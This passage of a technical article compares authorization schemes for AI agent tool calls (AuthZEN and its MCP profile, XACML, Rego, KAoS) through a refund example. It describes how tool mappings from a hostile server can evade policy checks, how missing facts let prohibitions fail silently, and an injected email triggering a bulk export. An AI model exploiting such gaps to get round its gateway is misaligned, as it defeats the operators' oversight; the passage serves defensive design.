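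Until then, a decision point has two ways around the gap. The request's context may describe the enforcement point's capabilities, so a policy can refuse the refund unless the gateway has declared that it can send the email. Both sides must use the same name for the capability. The decision point can also deny the request and state what would make it acceptable, instead of approving it with a condition attached. In one example from Gazitt and colleagues, the reply is false and its context describes the stronger login required. A gateway that cannot read the context still refuses the request. This second method works for conditions that someone can satisfy before the action, such as a login, but not for duties that accompany it, such as logging.

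### From tool arguments to an authorization request

AuthZEN doesn't specify where each fact goes in the request. The refund amount could be a property of the action, as above, or an entry in the context. If the gateway puts the amount in one place and the policy reads the other, the amount will be missing from the evaluation. A permission for refunds below $500 would then probably fail to match, which is safe, but a prohibition on refunds above $500 might also fail to match and let a large refund through.

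For tool calls, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in the draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a scheme called COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZen"), in which each tool comes with instructions for building the request. When an MCP server lists its tools, it marks each compatible tool and adds a mapping to the description of that tool's arguments. The mapping consists of short formulas in CEL, Google's Common Expression Language. These formulas can use the arguments of the call and the claims in the access token, which are statements signed by the login service. The table shows a possible mapping for the refund tool.

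| Part of the request | Formula in the mapping | Result for John's call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject type | `'user'` | user |
| Subject identifier | `token.sub` | john@example.com |
| Action name | None: the tool's name by default | refund |
| Resource type | `'order'` | order |
| Resource identifier | `params.arguments.order_id` | 1042 |
| Context: agent | `token.client_id` | customer-service-agent |
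| Context: amount | `params.arguments.amount` | 300 |

When the call arrives, the enforcement point validates the token, evaluates the formulas and sends the result to the decision point. If a formula fails, for example because the call has no order number, the enforcement point must not run the tool. The client can also see the mapping, which helps the model supply the arguments the check needs.

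One tool call can need several permissions. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier's example, a tool that copies a file needs permission to read the source and to write to the destination. The mapping produces two questions, which the enforcement point sends in one message. It may run the tool only if both answers are true.

When a single reply is true, the enforcement point "MUST allow the tool call to proceed". The draft makes no exception for a context that the enforcement point cannot interpret. AuthZEN lets the enforcement point reject the request in that case, but the draft, taken literally, does not, so the gateway that does not recognize the email obligation would have to pay the refund. The omission may be an oversight, since the draft contains little about the reply's context. If so, the working group can correct it with one sentence.

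### Who writes the mapping

The draft leaves the mapping to the MCP server, which is a natural choice because the server's developer knows what the arguments mean. But a mapping can contain policy decisions. In one of Tulshibagwale and Olivier's examples, a tool transfers funds between accounts, and its mapping sends the decision point a sensitivity of "high" if the amount exceeds 10,000 and "standard" otherwise. The request doesn't include the amount, so a bank cannot set a limit of 5,000 in its policy, because its decision point cannot tell a transfer of 4,000 from one of 9,000. The formula also ignores the currency, so 10,001 yen counts as high and 9,999 dollars as standard. The example is only meant to illustrate the syntax, but developers may copy its formula.

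A mapping can also undermine the check on identity. The draft requires at least one field of the subject to come from the token. A mapping that took the subject's type from the token and the identifier from the call's arguments would meet this requirement but let the model name any user. A server could likewise replace the formula for the amount with the constant 1, so that every refund looked like a one-dollar refund. Both mappings would pass the checks that Tulshibagwale and Olivier advise enforcement points to make, which are that a mapping is well formed and that the arguments it refers to exist.

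The risk of letting a server supply its own mapping depends on what the policy protects. A hostile refund server with access to the company's money could pay out any sum regardless of the mapping, so trusting it with the mapping adds little risk. The risk is greater when sending the data is itself the harm. For example, a company's policy may forbid its agents to send customer records to outside services, but an outside translation server could supply a mapping that omits the text to be translated. The decision point then does not receive the records, and the gateway sends them to the server. The company that operates the gateway should therefore write the mapping for any server run by another organization, or at least review it and block the tool if the mapping changes.

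In March 2026 the working group argued over whether the mappings should be standard or specific to each tool. *Updated COAZ proposal*, a message to the group's mailing list from Auto De Medeiros at Bloomberg (2026), gives the example of a tool that fetches files. The enforcement point could query whether the user may call that tool, with the file name as context, or whether the user may read that particular file. Any MCP product could use the first kind of query, and an earlier proposal by Martin Besozzi took this approach. Auto De Medeiros prefers the second because most MCP tools give access to existing systems that already have permissions for their files and records. He would keep standard queries for other operations, such as listing a server's tools, and accepts that some calls may need both kinds of check.

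A few hours later, in *Updated COAZ proposal*, Babeanu (2026) of the identity company IndyKite endorsed the message but concluded instead that the group should first agree on how to turn an MCP message into an AuthZEN request. He thought that how servers advertise their mappings was secondary and belonged in a separate profile for MCP rather than one for AuthZEN.

Trust also bears on the choice, although neither message covers it. A gateway can build the standard question from the MCP message and the token alone, so the tool server can't influence what the decision point receives. This requires a new set of rules about tools alongside the existing rules about files. The question about the file reuses permissions that the company already maintains, but someone who knows the tool has to write the translation. John's refund probably needs both a standard check on whether he may use the refund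 tool through an agent at all and a specific check on the order and the amount.

Marking a tool as compatible does not protect it, whichever mapping the group chooses. Tulshibagwale and Olivier warn that no AuthZEN check takes place unless an enforcement point on the call's path reads the mapping.

### Holding a call for approval

Some refunds should go ahead only after a person has looked at them. Suppose the company requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $200. John's $300 refund is now neither allowed nor forbidden, because the decision depends on something that has not happened yet. A gateway can handle the call in five steps:

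1. The decision point finds that the policies would permit the refund with an approval, and that there is none.
2. The gateway stores the call and shows the supervisor the tool, the user and the exact arguments.
3. The supervisor approves or rejects it through a channel that the agent cannot write to.
4. The gateway submits the stored call to the decision point again, this time with the approval, and forwards it only if the answer is yes.
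5. If the supervisor has not responded by a deadline, the gateway refuses the call.

Checking the policies first means the supervisor doesn't have to review refunds that the policies would forbid even with approval. The second check is necessary because the supervisor may take two days to respond, and in that time the order may pass its ninetieth day or an administrator may withdraw John's permission. An approval should satisfy one condition of a permission and leave the prohibitions in force.

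XACML can express the hold as a Permit with an obligation to obtain approval, since a deny-biased gateway must refuse the request if it cannot obtain that approval. The same reply is risky under AuthZEN, because the gateway may ignore the condition and make the payment. A safer reply is false, with the missing approval given as the reason in the context, as in the stronger-login example.

The COAZ draft in effect requires this second method. When the decision point replies false, the enforcement point must return an error to the client, so the gateway cannot silently hold the call until the supervisor responds. The agent has to repeat the call after the approval, and the model may compose it differently the second time. The gateway therefore has to tie the approval to the exact arguments, so that an approval for $300 on one order does not cover $300 on another, and cancel it after one use.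 The draft also has a single error code for all refusals by the decision point, so the agent can learn whether to wait or give up only from the accompanying text, if there is any.

The decision point could instead delay its reply until the supervisor responds, but the gateway would then keep a request open for hours. Over an ordinary web connection, the gateway could not easily tell a slow supervisor from a crashed decision point. COPS would handle this better because its keep-alive messages continue while a request is pending.

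### Changing a call

A decision point can also allow an action in a modified form. In COPS, it can send replacement data, which the router substitutes for data in the message it is handling. A refund gateway could similarly reduce a $700 request to $499 and forward it.

Such a change can mislead the agent. Unless the gateway reports that it lowered the amount, the agent may tell the customer that the $700 it requested is on its way. The customer may then complain, or the agent may notice the shortfall and request the rest in a second call, which is also below the limit. Changes that only narrow a call, such as capping the number of records a search returns, are less likely to cause trouble, though the agent still needs to know that its results are incomplete. Gateways can also filter a tool's output, which protects data but happens too late to prevent an action.

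If the gateway changes a call, the decision point has to evaluate the version that the tool will receive. For instance, the gateway may fill in a missing account number, and John may have no right to use that account. The gateway should also make its changes before it shows the call to the supervisor, so that she approves the call that will run. If a header repeats a changed argument, the gateway has to update the header too.

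AuthZEN's loose rule is most harmful when a reply alters the request. If a reply of true has "reduce the amount to $499" in its context, a gateway that ignores the context will allow the full $700 refund. In COPS, a router that did not recognize the replacement data would have to delete its request. With AuthZEN, the decision point should refuse the $700 call and give the limit as the reason. The agent can then request a smaller refund, so the amount in its own call matches what the customer receives.

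### Withdrawing a decision

In COPS, the decision point can revoke a permission while the router is still using it. AuthZEN has no equivalent, because its decision point only responds to calls from the enforcement point. This matters little for an ordinary refund, which is complete once the tool has run. If the gateway queries the decision point on every call, a new limit applies from the next call.

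To support this ability, the COPS decision point has to store every open request, and the two sides have to compare their records after a broken connection. That work is hardly worthwhile for a single refund.

Withdrawing a decision still matters when time passes between the decision and the end of its effects. This happens when a refund waits for a supervisor, though the second check in the approval procedure handles that case without a message from the decision point. It also happens when a gateway reuses a decision. If the gateway stores a permission for five minutes to save time, John keeps his refund rights for up to five minutes after an administrator removes them. Storing permissions only briefly limits the damage, and a notice from the decision point would end the stored permission immediately.

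Long-running tools are the hardest case. Suppose an agent starts an export of a million customer records, and ten minutes later the security team finds that an injected email prompted it. The decision to allow the export may have been correct given the facts at the time. To stop the export, the gateway must receive a new decision and be able to halt the tool. With AuthZEN, it can get a new decision only by repeating its request at intervals, so a gateway that checks once a minute may let the export run for almost another minute. With a protocol like COPS, the decision point could immediately send an instruction to stop, and the gateway would return a report message indicating whether it had stopped the export.

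## How XACML and Rego reach a decision

When the decision point receives John's refund request, it has to find the rules that apply, evaluate them and combine the results into one decision. XACML and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, do this differently, and the difference matters most when a fact is missing. If the $300 request has no order date, the XACML version of the refund policy normally produces an error, while the most natural Rego version allows the refund.

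### XACML's rules, policies and policy sets

XACML 1.0 became an OASIS standard in February 2003. Version 2.0 followed in February 2005 and version 3.0 in January 2013, according to OASIS. In February 2026 the XACML committee published drafts that separate the language from XML. The core language is now called ACAL, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines only its XML form. OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026) names only three voting members of the committee.

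In XACML 3.0, the smallest unit is a rule. It has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and usually a condition, an expression that is true or false for a given request. It may also have a target, a set of simple comparisons that selects which requests the rule applies to. If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the target doesn't match or the condition is false, it returns NotApplicable.

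A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm. A policy set groups policies or other policy sets in the same way, so a company can combine the finance department's policy with the legal department's without merging the texts. Policies and policy sets have their own targets, which serve mainly as an index, so a decision point with thousands of policies can retrieve only the few that concern refunds.

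According to OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, the 2026 redesign simplifies this structure by merging policies and policy sets into one construct and removing targets from rules, since a condition can serve the same purpose.

Without its XML, the refund policy looks like this:

```
Policy "refunds"
  Target:               the action is "refund"
  Combining algorithm:  deny-overrides

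  Permission   Effect:     Permit
               Condition:  the user is John and the amount is below 500

  Prohibition  Effect:     Deny
               Condition:  the order date is more than 90 days ago
```

The three best-known combining algorithms work as follows when no rule produces an error:

- **Deny-overrides** returns Deny if any rule returns Deny. Otherwise it returns Permit if any rule returns Permit.
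- **Permit-overrides** returns Permit if any rule returns Permit. Otherwise it returns Deny if any rule returns Deny.
- **First-applicable** goes through the rules in the order in which the author listed them and returns the first Permit or Deny it finds.

If every rule returns NotApplicable, so do all three.

For the $300 refund on a three-week-old order, the permission's condition is true, so that rule returns Permit. The prohibition's condition is false, so that rule returns NotApplicable. Because there is a Permit and no Deny, the policy returns Permit under deny-overrides.

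The $700 refund on the same order fails the permission's amount test, and the order is still recent, so both rules and the policy return NotApplicable. A deny-biased enforcement point therefore refuses the refund.

OASIS recommends writing a policy that turns such gaps into an explicit Deny. The author can do this by putting the refund policy inside a policy set that uses another standard algorithm, deny-unless-permit, which returns Permit if any member of the set returns Permit, and Deny in every other case. Adding a deny-everything rule to the refund policy itself would also block the $300 refund, because that policy uses deny-overrides.

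Deny-unless-permit is safe as the top-level combining algorithm only if each prohibition is in the same policy as the permissions it limits. If the legal department writes the 90-day prohibition as a separate policy beside the refund policy, then for a $300 refund on a four-month-old order, the refund policy returns Permit, the prohibition returns Deny, and the combined decision is Permit. The algorithm also turns every error into a Deny, so you can no longer tell from the log whether an order was too old or its date was missing.

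### The $300 request without its date

Now suppose the gateway leaves out the order date and the order database is down. OASIS defines what a decision point does at each stage:

1. The prohibition refers to the order date by category, name and data type. The decision point requests it from the context handler, the component that assembles the facts for a decision. The handler finds no date in the request and gets none from the database.
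2. The reference has a setting called MustBePresent. If it is true, a missing date makes the reference Indeterminate. If it is false, which is the default, the reference returns an empty bag. A bag is XACML's collection type, needed because a user may have several roles or a request several dates.
3. To compare one date with another, the author has probably applied a function called one-and-only, which takes the single value out of a bag. An empty bag makes this function Indeterminate, so the condition is Indeterminate under either setting.
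4. The rule has the effect Deny, so it returns Indeterminate{D}. The letter records that without the error the rule could have returned Deny but never Permit.
5. The permission doesn't use the date, so it returns Permit as before.
6. Deny-overrides combines a Permit and an Indeterminate{D} into Indeterminate{DP}, because with the date the policy could have returned either decision.
7. The decision point removes the letters and replies with a plain Indeterminate.

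A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses the refund, unless it can find the order date and resend the request. MustBePresent didn't affect the decision, but it helps the enforcement point identify what is missing. If it is true, any status code the decision point sends for the error must be the one for a missing attribute, and the reply may name the order date. The decision point must not list an attribute that the request already contained, so the two components can't repeat this exchange forever.

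The letters inside the braces are called extended Indeterminate values. They let a combining algorithm ignore an error that could not have changed the outcome. With its error cases included, deny-overrides tests for these results in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Any Deny gives Deny.
2. Any Indeterminate{DP} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
3. An Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
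4. An Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{D}.
5. A Permit gives Permit.
6. An Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{P}.
7. Anything else gives NotApplicable.

If John requests a refund on a four-month-old order and the amount is missing, the permission fails with Indeterminate{P}, but the prohibition returns Deny, so the result is Deny despite the missing amount. Similarly, under the fifth test, if a second permission, say for supervisors, fails because the user's rank is unknown, John's own Permit still stands.

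The choice of algorithm decides what happens to the undated refund:

| Request | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, permission listed first | First-applicable, prohibition listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, three-week-old order | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $700, three-week-old order | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
| $300, four-month-old order | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
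| $300, no order date | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |

Permit-overrides permits the request whenever the permission applies, even if the prohibition applies too, so it is wrong for this policy even when every fact is present. First-applicable works if the prohibition comes first, but reordering the rules then changes the policy's meaning.

XACML's early versions had no extended Indeterminate values. For policy sets, the old deny-overrides algorithm returned Deny if any policy was Indeterminate, so a failed lookup in one department's permission could block a refund that another department's policy allowed. OASIS recommends the new algorithms for new policies. The old and new deny-overrides have the same name, and their identifiers differ only in a version number. Two sample policies in the version 3.0 standard still use the old identifier, so an author who copies one gets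 the old behaviour.

### How an XACML prohibition can fail silently

The trace above depends on one-and-only, which would fail if a refund covered several orders and the request therefore contained several dates. To handle such requests, the policy author would sensibly switch to any-of, which is true if a comparison holds for at least one value in the bag. The prohibition would then apply if any of the dates were too old.

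For an empty bag, though, any-of is false because there is no value to satisfy the comparison. With MustBePresent at its default, the decision point reports no error when the date is missing. The prohibition returns NotApplicable, the permission returns Permit, and the gateway pays the undated refund.

If the gateway sent the order's age in days, the author could move the 90-day test into the rule's target, but a target comparison with an empty bag is also false. Setting MustBePresent to true prevents the problem in both places, and authors should probably set it for every attribute used in a prohibition.

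OASIS warns about this kind of rule in general, using the example of a policy that permits access unless the user is a credit risk. If the decision point can't determine that someone is a credit risk, because a server is down or the user has hidden the information, that person gets access. OASIS notes that some authorities advise against negative rules altogether, but XACML keeps them because they can be very efficient.

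The refund policy can do without a separate prohibition. If the permission requires both an amount below $500 and an order date within the last 90 days, a missing date makes the permission fail, and a deny-biased gateway refuses the refund. The disadvantage is that a condition inside John's permission would not limit other permissions added later, such as one for supervisors, so each author would have to remember to repeat the 90-day condition. A separate prohibition would limit the new permissions automatically.

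XACML's requirements are also hard to interpret. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that a standard written in English paragraphs invites misinterpretation, and wrote a formal semantics for version 3.0 to avoid this. The 2017 edition of the standard gives pseudocode for the combining algorithms and makes it binding over the prose, but the criticism still applies elsewhere. For example, a passage on security requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, and cites the section on enforcement points. But that section also defines permit-biased enforcement points, which can allow access without a Permit.

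### Open Policy Agent and Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source decision engine that any program can query. The program that queries it is the enforcement point. The company Styra created OPA in 2016, and it is now a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* lists uses in Kubernetes, microservices, API gateways and the pipelines that build and release software.

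OPA policies are written in Rego, which is based on Datalog, according to a tutorial by the security company Snyk. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and a query returns whatever follows from them. Datalog's facts are flat, like rows in a table. Rego mainly adds support for structured documents, according to *Rego*, part of the documentation for Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform. In practice, these documents are JSON, with objects and lists nested to any depth. The request arrives as a document called `input`, and background facts, such as a list of employees, are in another called `data`.

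A Rego rule gives a name a value when every condition in its body holds. The order of the conditions doesn't affect the result. If several rules share a name, the name is true when any of them succeeds.

In Rego, if no rule succeeds, the name is undefined, meaning it has no value. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* gives the example of a rule that collects site names into a set containing "dev", "prod" and "smoke1". A rule that looks up "prod" in the set is true, but a query for "smoke2" returns "undefined decision" rather than false. A reference to a field missing from the input is also undefined, and so, usually, is any line that uses it.

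### The refund policy in Rego

The version below reads the request in the AuthZEN format, with the order date added to the resource's properties.

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not prohibited
}

permitted if {
    input.subject.id == "john@example.com"
    input.action.name == "refund"
    input.action.properties.amount < 500
}

prohibited if {
    ordered := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.resource.properties.order_date)
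    time.now_ns() > time.add_date(ordered, 0, 0, 90)
}
```

The last rule converts the order date to nanoseconds, adds 90 days and checks whether that moment has passed. The `allow` rule implements deny-overrides, which Rego doesn't have built in. The `default` line makes `allow` false when no rule gives it a value.

For the $300 refund on a three-week-old order, all three lines of `permitted` succeed. The comparison in `prohibited` fails, so `prohibited` is undefined. In Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so `not prohibited` succeeds and `allow` is true.

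For the $700 refund, the amount fails the test and `permitted` is undefined. The body of `allow` fails, and the default makes the decision false.

If the $300 request has no order date, the reference to `order_date` is undefined, so the first line of `prohibited` has no value and the rule fails. `prohibited` is then undefined, as it would be if the order were recent, so `not prohibited` succeeds, `allow` is true and the gateway pays.

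XACML returns different results for a condition that is false and one that the decision point couldn't evaluate. Rego mostly gives the same result for both, and `not` turns that result into a success. By default, OPA treats an error in a built-in function, such as the date parser, as undefined, so a malformed date has the same effect as a missing one.

Default deny does not protect against the missing date, because the `default` line applies only when `allow` has no value, and the missing date leaves `allow` true. Default deny works when the missing fact is one that a permission needs. For example, if the request has no amount, `permitted` fails and the refund is refused.

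An author can guard against the missing date by testing for the good case and prohibiting everything else:

```rego
recent if {
    ordered := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.resource.properties.order_date)
    time.now_ns() <= time.add_date(ordered, 0, 0, 90)
}

prohibited if not recent
```

These rules replace the earlier `prohibited`. An old, malformed or missing date leaves `recent` undefined and so now blocks the refund. The prohibition still limits any permission added later.

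Another guard is to fill in missing values before any rule reads them. Octopus Deploy's *Exploring Rego*, a book on the language, covers the use of `object.get` for this. The function takes an object, a key and a default to return if the key is missing. With a default date in 1970, an undated order counts as very old and the gateway refuses the refund. But if the policy applies the function to `input.resource.properties` and the request has no properties, the first argument is undefined, so the whole call is undefined and doesn't return the default. Passing `input` as the object and the full path to the date as the key avoids this.

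Both guards make an undated order look like an old one, so the agent may tell a customer that the order is past its ninetieth day when in fact the database was down. XACML's status code can keep the two cases apart. In Rego the author has to write a rule for that, but it is a short one, because a decision can be any JSON value:

```rego
reasons contains "order date missing" if not input.resource.properties.order_date

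response := {"decision": allow, "context": {"reasons": reasons}}
```

If the gateway queries `response`, it receives an AuthZEN reply with a reason that the agent can pass on.

### Brevity, general data and tests

Rego policies are much shorter than XACML policies. OASIS's simplest sample policy has one rule, which lets anyone with an email address at one company do anything, and it takes 39 lines of XML. The sample rule that lets patients read their own medical records takes 88 lines, and would take about five in Rego. Length matters for security because longer policies are harder to review. The JSON and YAML forms planned for XACML's successor should narrow the gap, and OASIS lists readability and easier auditing among its aims for them.

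Rego also accepts any JSON document as input. An XACML request describes someone trying to act on a resource. That format works well for a request to issue a refund, but it is awkward for checking whether a server's configuration file is acceptable. A Rego rule can check the file's contents directly, which helps to explain why OPA spread to Kubernetes and release pipelines.

This generality makes Rego's type checking weaker than XACML's. XACML declares the type of every attribute and function, so a tool can find a mismatch when the author saves the policy. Rego usually has no type information for a field in `input`, and it compares values of different types using a fixed order in which null comes before every number. If a call gives the amount as null, the test `amount < 500` succeeds. A refund tool might treat a null amount as a full refund, so the permission should also check that the amount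 is a number.

OPA includes a test runner, and tests are themselves Rego rules. This one catches the missing-date error:

```rego
test_undated_refund_is_refused if {
    not allow with input as {
        "subject": {"id": "john@example.com"},
        "action": {"name": "refund", "properties": {"amount": 300}},
        "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "1042"}
    }
}
```

The test fails against the original policy and passes against the corrected one, but the author has to think of it. The tools can also report which lines the tests have run, but that report could mislead here. Tests with a three-week-old order, a four-month-old order and a $700 refund would together run every line of the original policy and pass despite the error.

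For XACML, testing and analysis come from separate projects. OASIS lists one of them, the University of Florence's FACPL, on its committee page. FACPL translates XACML policies into its own language and looks for missing or additional attributes that could lead to unexpected decisions, so nobody has to guess which test would reveal such an error.

### What Rego leaves to convention

XACML defines the four possible decisions and different kinds of enforcement point, and it requires each policy to name its combining algorithm. With Rego, policy authors and enforcement point developers have to agree on all of this themselves.

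| Matter | XACML 3.0 | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the decision | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Any JSON value |
| A prohibition outweighs a permission | Deny-overrides | The author writes `not prohibited` into `allow` |
| One permission is enough | Permit-overrides | Several rules named `allow` |
| The first matching rule decides | First-applicable | A chain of `else` branches |
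| No rule applies | NotApplicable | Undefined, unless the author sets a default |
| A fact is missing | Indeterminate, or false for an empty bag | Usually undefined |

The names `allow` and `deny` have no special meaning in Rego. If the legal department adds a rule called `deny` to the refund package and nobody changes `allow` to refer to it, the rule has no effect on a gateway that queries `allow`. In an XACML policy with deny-overrides, a new Deny rule takes effect as soon as someone adds it.

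The form of the decision also varies. One team's policies may return true or false, while another's may return a set of error messages, where an empty set means the request is acceptable. An enforcement point built for one form can't interpret the other.

Both the policy and the gateway have to deny by default. If the gateway queries OPA over HTTP and the value is undefined, OPA reports success, but its reply contains no result. A gateway that blocks a call only when the result is false would let this call through. The `default` line prevents this for `allow`, unless the gateway's configuration misspells the package name, in which case OPA finds neither the policy nor its default. The gateway therefore has to treat anything except true as a refusal, as a deny-biased enforcement point does in XACML.

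A tool gateway shows how these conventions matter in practice. The gateway that Red Hat published in December 2025 checks whether a user's token lists the requested tool among her roles. In Rego, with the MCP message and the verified token as input, a check of this kind could look like this:

```rego
package gateway

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.method == "tools/call"
    input.params.name in input.token.roles
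}
```

The rule grants permission, so it fails safely when facts are missing. For example, a token without roles gets no access to any tool. The rule covers only calls, so the gateway needs another rule before an agent can list its tools. A Rego rule can return the whole set of tools the user may see, whereas an XACML policy would have to decide on each tool separately.

Like Red Hat's, this check ignores the refund amount. Suppose an administrator tries to add the $500 limit by writing a second rule:

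```rego
allow if {
    input.params.name == "refund"
    input.params.arguments.amount < 500
}
```

This makes the policy looser. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so the original rule still allows the $700 refund, and the new one allows refunds below $500 for users without the refund role. A second rule with the effect Permit would do the same in XACML, but there the administrator could add the limit as a Deny and leave the existing rule alone. In Rego, the original rule has to change:

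```rego
allow if {
    input.method == "tools/call"
    input.params.name in input.token.roles
    not over_limit
}

over_limit if {
    input.params.name == "refund"
    not within_limit
}

within_limit if {
    is_number(input.params.arguments.amount)
    input.params.arguments.amount < 500
}
```

These rules replace both earlier versions of `allow`. A refund with a missing or null amount now fails the test in `within_limit`, so the gateway refuses it, as it does the $700 refund.

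## How KAoS guards decided for software agents

KAoS, a policy system for software agents, would normally refuse the undated $300 refund that the natural Rego policy allows. It treats a missing fact as if it matched a prohibition. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed the system, with funding mainly from US military agencies and NASA. *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) dates the first version of KAoS to the mid-1990s.

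KAoS governed software agents, which were programs that did a job without constant supervision. In one military exercise, an agent had to locate a hostile submarine and another sent it reports from underwater sensors. Other agents ran on robots. These agents predate today's language models, but the worry was similar, since a buggy or malicious agent left to itself could do severe damage. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues therefore wanted policies that would bind an agent without its consent or even its knowledge. Wherever possible, the system was to block a forbidden action beforehand instead of punishing the agent later.

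### From the administration tool to the enforcer

Suppose the refund company ran KAoS and wanted to forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The policy would travel as follows:

1. An administrator opens the KAoS Policy Administration Tool, or KPAT, which is the policy administration point. It shows a generic English sentence, in which an actor is permitted, forbidden or required to perform some action with certain attributes. The administrator clicks on each part to fill it in, and KPAT offers only choices that fit the earlier ones.
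2. KPAT translates the sentence into a formal language and submits it to the directory service, which stores all policies.
3. The directory service compares the new policy with those in force and looks for conflicts.
4. It works out which agents the policy could apply to and sends it only to their guards. A guard is the local decision point, usually one for each Java virtual machine, the program in which Java agents run.
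5. The guard looks for an enforcer that can intercept refunds, and creates one from a shared registry if it has none.
6. When an agent attempts a refund, the enforcer holds the action, sends the guard a description of it, and then blocks or allows it.

Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues used the term "policy decision point" for different components in two papers. In 2003, *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* applied it to a component that ruled on conflicts and on which agents could join a group. The check on each action could run inside the enforcer. A year later, *Integration of KAoS Policy Services with Semantic Web Services* applied the term to the guards.

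KPAT also uses the enforcer registry to list only actions that have an enforcer, so an administrator cannot write a policy that nothing would enforce. In XACML or Rego, an author can easily write a rule about an action that no enforcement point intercepts. However, the registry does not guarantee complete mediation.

What an enforcer could govern depended on where it was installed. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, enforcers built into the operating system or the virtual machine were the most powerful, since they could govern any program running there, however it was written. On the CoABS Grid, an agent platform funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, enforcement depended on the developer replacing one class name in the agent's code. Agents that kept the original class were not governed by the policies, and typically got very limited permissions when they dealt with governed agents.

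### Policies as classes of actions

KAoS writes policies in a description logic, a kind of formal language for defining classes and working out which of them contain or overlap others. The language was DAML at first and later its successor, OWL. Each policy belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Effect | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | Customer-service agents may issue refunds |
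| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | They may not refund orders more than 90 days old |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | After a refund above $200, the agent must email a supervisor |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | The agent need not send that email for refunds to employees |

The policy then points to a class of actions. Without its markup, the 90-day prohibition could look like this:

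```
Class OldOrderRefund
  a kind of:       RefundAction
  performed by:    only members of CustomerServiceAgents
  concerns order:  only members of OrdersOver90Days

Policy P2
  type:                 negative authorization
  controls:             OldOrderRefund
  site of enforcement:  the agent
  priority:             2
```

The policy applies to an action exactly when the action belongs to the class. The class definition contains all the conditions, so there is no if-then rule.

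With classes, an administrator does not have to list every action by name. If the ontology, the stored set of class definitions, declares a refund to be a kind of payment, a ban on payments covers refunds too, as well as any tool added later that is declared a payment. If a developer adds a voucher tool and forgets to declare it a payment, the ban does not cover it, and the policy text does not show the gap.

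Description logic also cannot express a condition in which one property of an action depends on another, such as a rule that employees may use only their own department's printers. Uszok and colleagues were adding such comparisons in 2004, and the 2008 version could test whether two properties had equal values. With that test, a refund policy could require the money to go to the account that paid for the order. This would block the refund to the wrong customer, which John's $500 limit allows.

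### How a guard checks an action

The enforcer describes an action by giving the agent's identifier, the names of the action's classes, and a list of properties with their values. To check a refund, the guard goes through its policies from highest precedence to lowest. A policy applies only if every property of the refund falls within the range the policy sets. The first policy that applies determines whether the refund is permitted or forbidden.

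In 2003, KAoS decided which policy took precedence by a number that the administrator assigned, and also considered when each policy was last updated. A permission with priority 3 therefore beat a prohibition with priority 2, which could not happen in Cedar. People found the numbers hard to assign and keep track of. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes an extension that ranks policies by who authorized them, how recent they are, how broad their subject or action is, or whether they forbid or permit. Choosing the last criterion would give much the same result as XACML's deny-overrides.

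The order date can be missing here as well. Under the rule Uszok and colleagues gave in 2003, if the description of an action gives no value for one of the action's properties, a prohibition counts as matching on that property and a permission does not. The undated refund therefore falls under the 90-day prohibition. If the prohibition outranks the permission, the enforcer blocks the refund, and the policy author doesn't have to write a special test or a default date. Uszok and colleagues reasoned that nobody could rule out that the missing value was a forbidden one. They left open whether the rule would suit every application, and it would clearly be a nuisance where enforcers often lack harmless details.

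If no policy applies, the guard uses a default set by the domain, which is a group of agents. Bradshaw and colleagues called a domain a tyranny if it forbids whatever no policy permits, and a democracy if it permits whatever no policy forbids. Their coalition exercise ran as a democracy. An agent can belong to several domains, and if their defaults differ, the default of the highest-priority domain applies. An agent could therefore lose the protection of default deny by joining a permissive, high-priority domain, so the policies on who may join a domain need the same care as the policies on refunds.

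An application can also send the guard a partly described action, such as a radio transmission without a power level, and the guard returns the range of permitted values. A refund agent could learn its limit this way before composing a call, if the company was willing to disclose it.

### Removing an overlap before deployment

The directory service checks for three kinds of conflict between policies: an action that is both permitted and forbidden, one that is both required and waived, and one that is required but forbidden. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues published a procedure in 2003 that rewrites one of the two conflicting policies before any guard receives it. They call this step harmonization. XACML, by contrast, combines permissions and prohibitions each time a request arrives.

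Suppose a permission with priority 1 lets all customer-service agents issue refunds on any order. An administrator then adds a prohibition, with priority 2, that stops trainees' agents from refunding orders more than 90 days old. The directory service finds that the two classes of actions overlap, since both include a trainee's agent refunding a four-month-old order. It keeps the prohibition, which has the higher priority, and removes the overlapping actions from the permission.

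To do this, it treats each policy as a combination of sets, one for each property. Let A be the lower-priority policy and B the higher. Up to n pieces replace A, and piece k is:

```
A = A1 × A2 × ... × An
B = B1 × B2 × ... × Bn

piece k = (A1 ∩ B1) × ... × (Ak-1 ∩ Bk-1) × (Ak \ Bk) × Ak+1 × ... × An
```

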